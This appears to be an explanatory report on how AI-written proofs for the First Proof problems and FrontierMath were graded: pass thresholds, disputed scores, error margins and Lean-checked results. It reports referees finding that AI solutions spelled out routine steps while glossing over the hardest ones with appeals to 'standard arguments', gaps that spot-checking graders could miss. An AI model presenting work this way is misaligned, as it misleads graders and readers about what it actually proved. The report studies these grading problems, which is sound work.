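Final answers would have been of little use on these ten problems. Four of them give the conclusion and require only a proof. Another four are yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would get two of those right on average.

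The third problem had no complete reference answer. It concerns weights that add up to 1, each attached to a coin that lands heads with probability p. The total weight on heads is p on average, and the task is to find every p for which the chance of reaching at least that average is at least p. The people who posed the problem could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, but they suspect that it may hold up to 1/3. One system proved it for several families of values, including one that seems to be new, and passed. Another correctly ruled out every value above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. Its answer may well be right, but the referees rejected the proof because they found a counterexample to a lemma used in the rest of the argument.

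The referees also noticed that AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". A grader who checked a few steps at random could easily miss such a gap.

### The "minor revisions" standard

A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to treat a mathematical error or gap as minor if a mathematician in the field could fix it reliably enough that nobody would need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution passed even if its writing or citations were poor.

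A pass therefore doesn't mean that every step is right, and other standards give different results. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two policies that treat missing arguments differently. Its policy for olympiad solutions treats a missing argument as a substantial gap if the result depends on it and it isn't routine, even when the final answer is correct. Its policy for First Proof's problems treats the same gap as minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason that route fails. A solution that leaves a hard lemma unproved could therefore fail under the olympiad policy and pass under the First Proof policy.

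The threshold affected the published scores. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives the best system, ProofCouncil, 6 out of 10. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives it 6 or 7 because some solutions were borderline. ProofCouncil is a program that calls several language models. Seven of the 10 problems had a passing solution from at least one of the four systems.

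In the third batch, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Incorrect answers could earn negative scores, to encourage systems to withhold them. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved 9 of the 10 problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 7, and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. Together, the systems solved all ten.

Ten problems are too few to estimate ability precisely. A score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. A score of 94% on an answer-only test with 300 problems has a margin of error of only about 3 points, but an unknown number of the correct answers may come from invalid solutions. Combining a large answer-only test with expert grading of a sample of its solutions would reduce both sources of error.

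### The position in late 2026

Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. At that level, about 94% of the correct answers would come with valid solutions even if β were 0.5, and about 74% if it were 0.8. But the leading models' scores are now so close that modest differences in their false positive rates could reverse their order.

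Much of the interest has therefore moved to open problems, where there is no reference answer and more of the results come with formal proofs. In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on ten OpenAI results with proofs that a program can check. In the October release, 42% of the 372 problems came with complete Lean certificates. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, with the main result proved in Lean, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026). FrontierMath: Open Problems already included a problem that amounts to disproving this conjecture.

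People still have to check that the formal statement in such a proof matches the problem. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they must also establish that the result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but according to SiliconANGLE, the model had instead found existing papers.

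Requiring a formal proof can also make a yes-or-no question safe to grade automatically. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom give models 68 open conjectures to prove or disprove in Lean, and a bare "true" or "false" gets no credit. If only the verdict counted, random guessing would get 34 right on average. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%).
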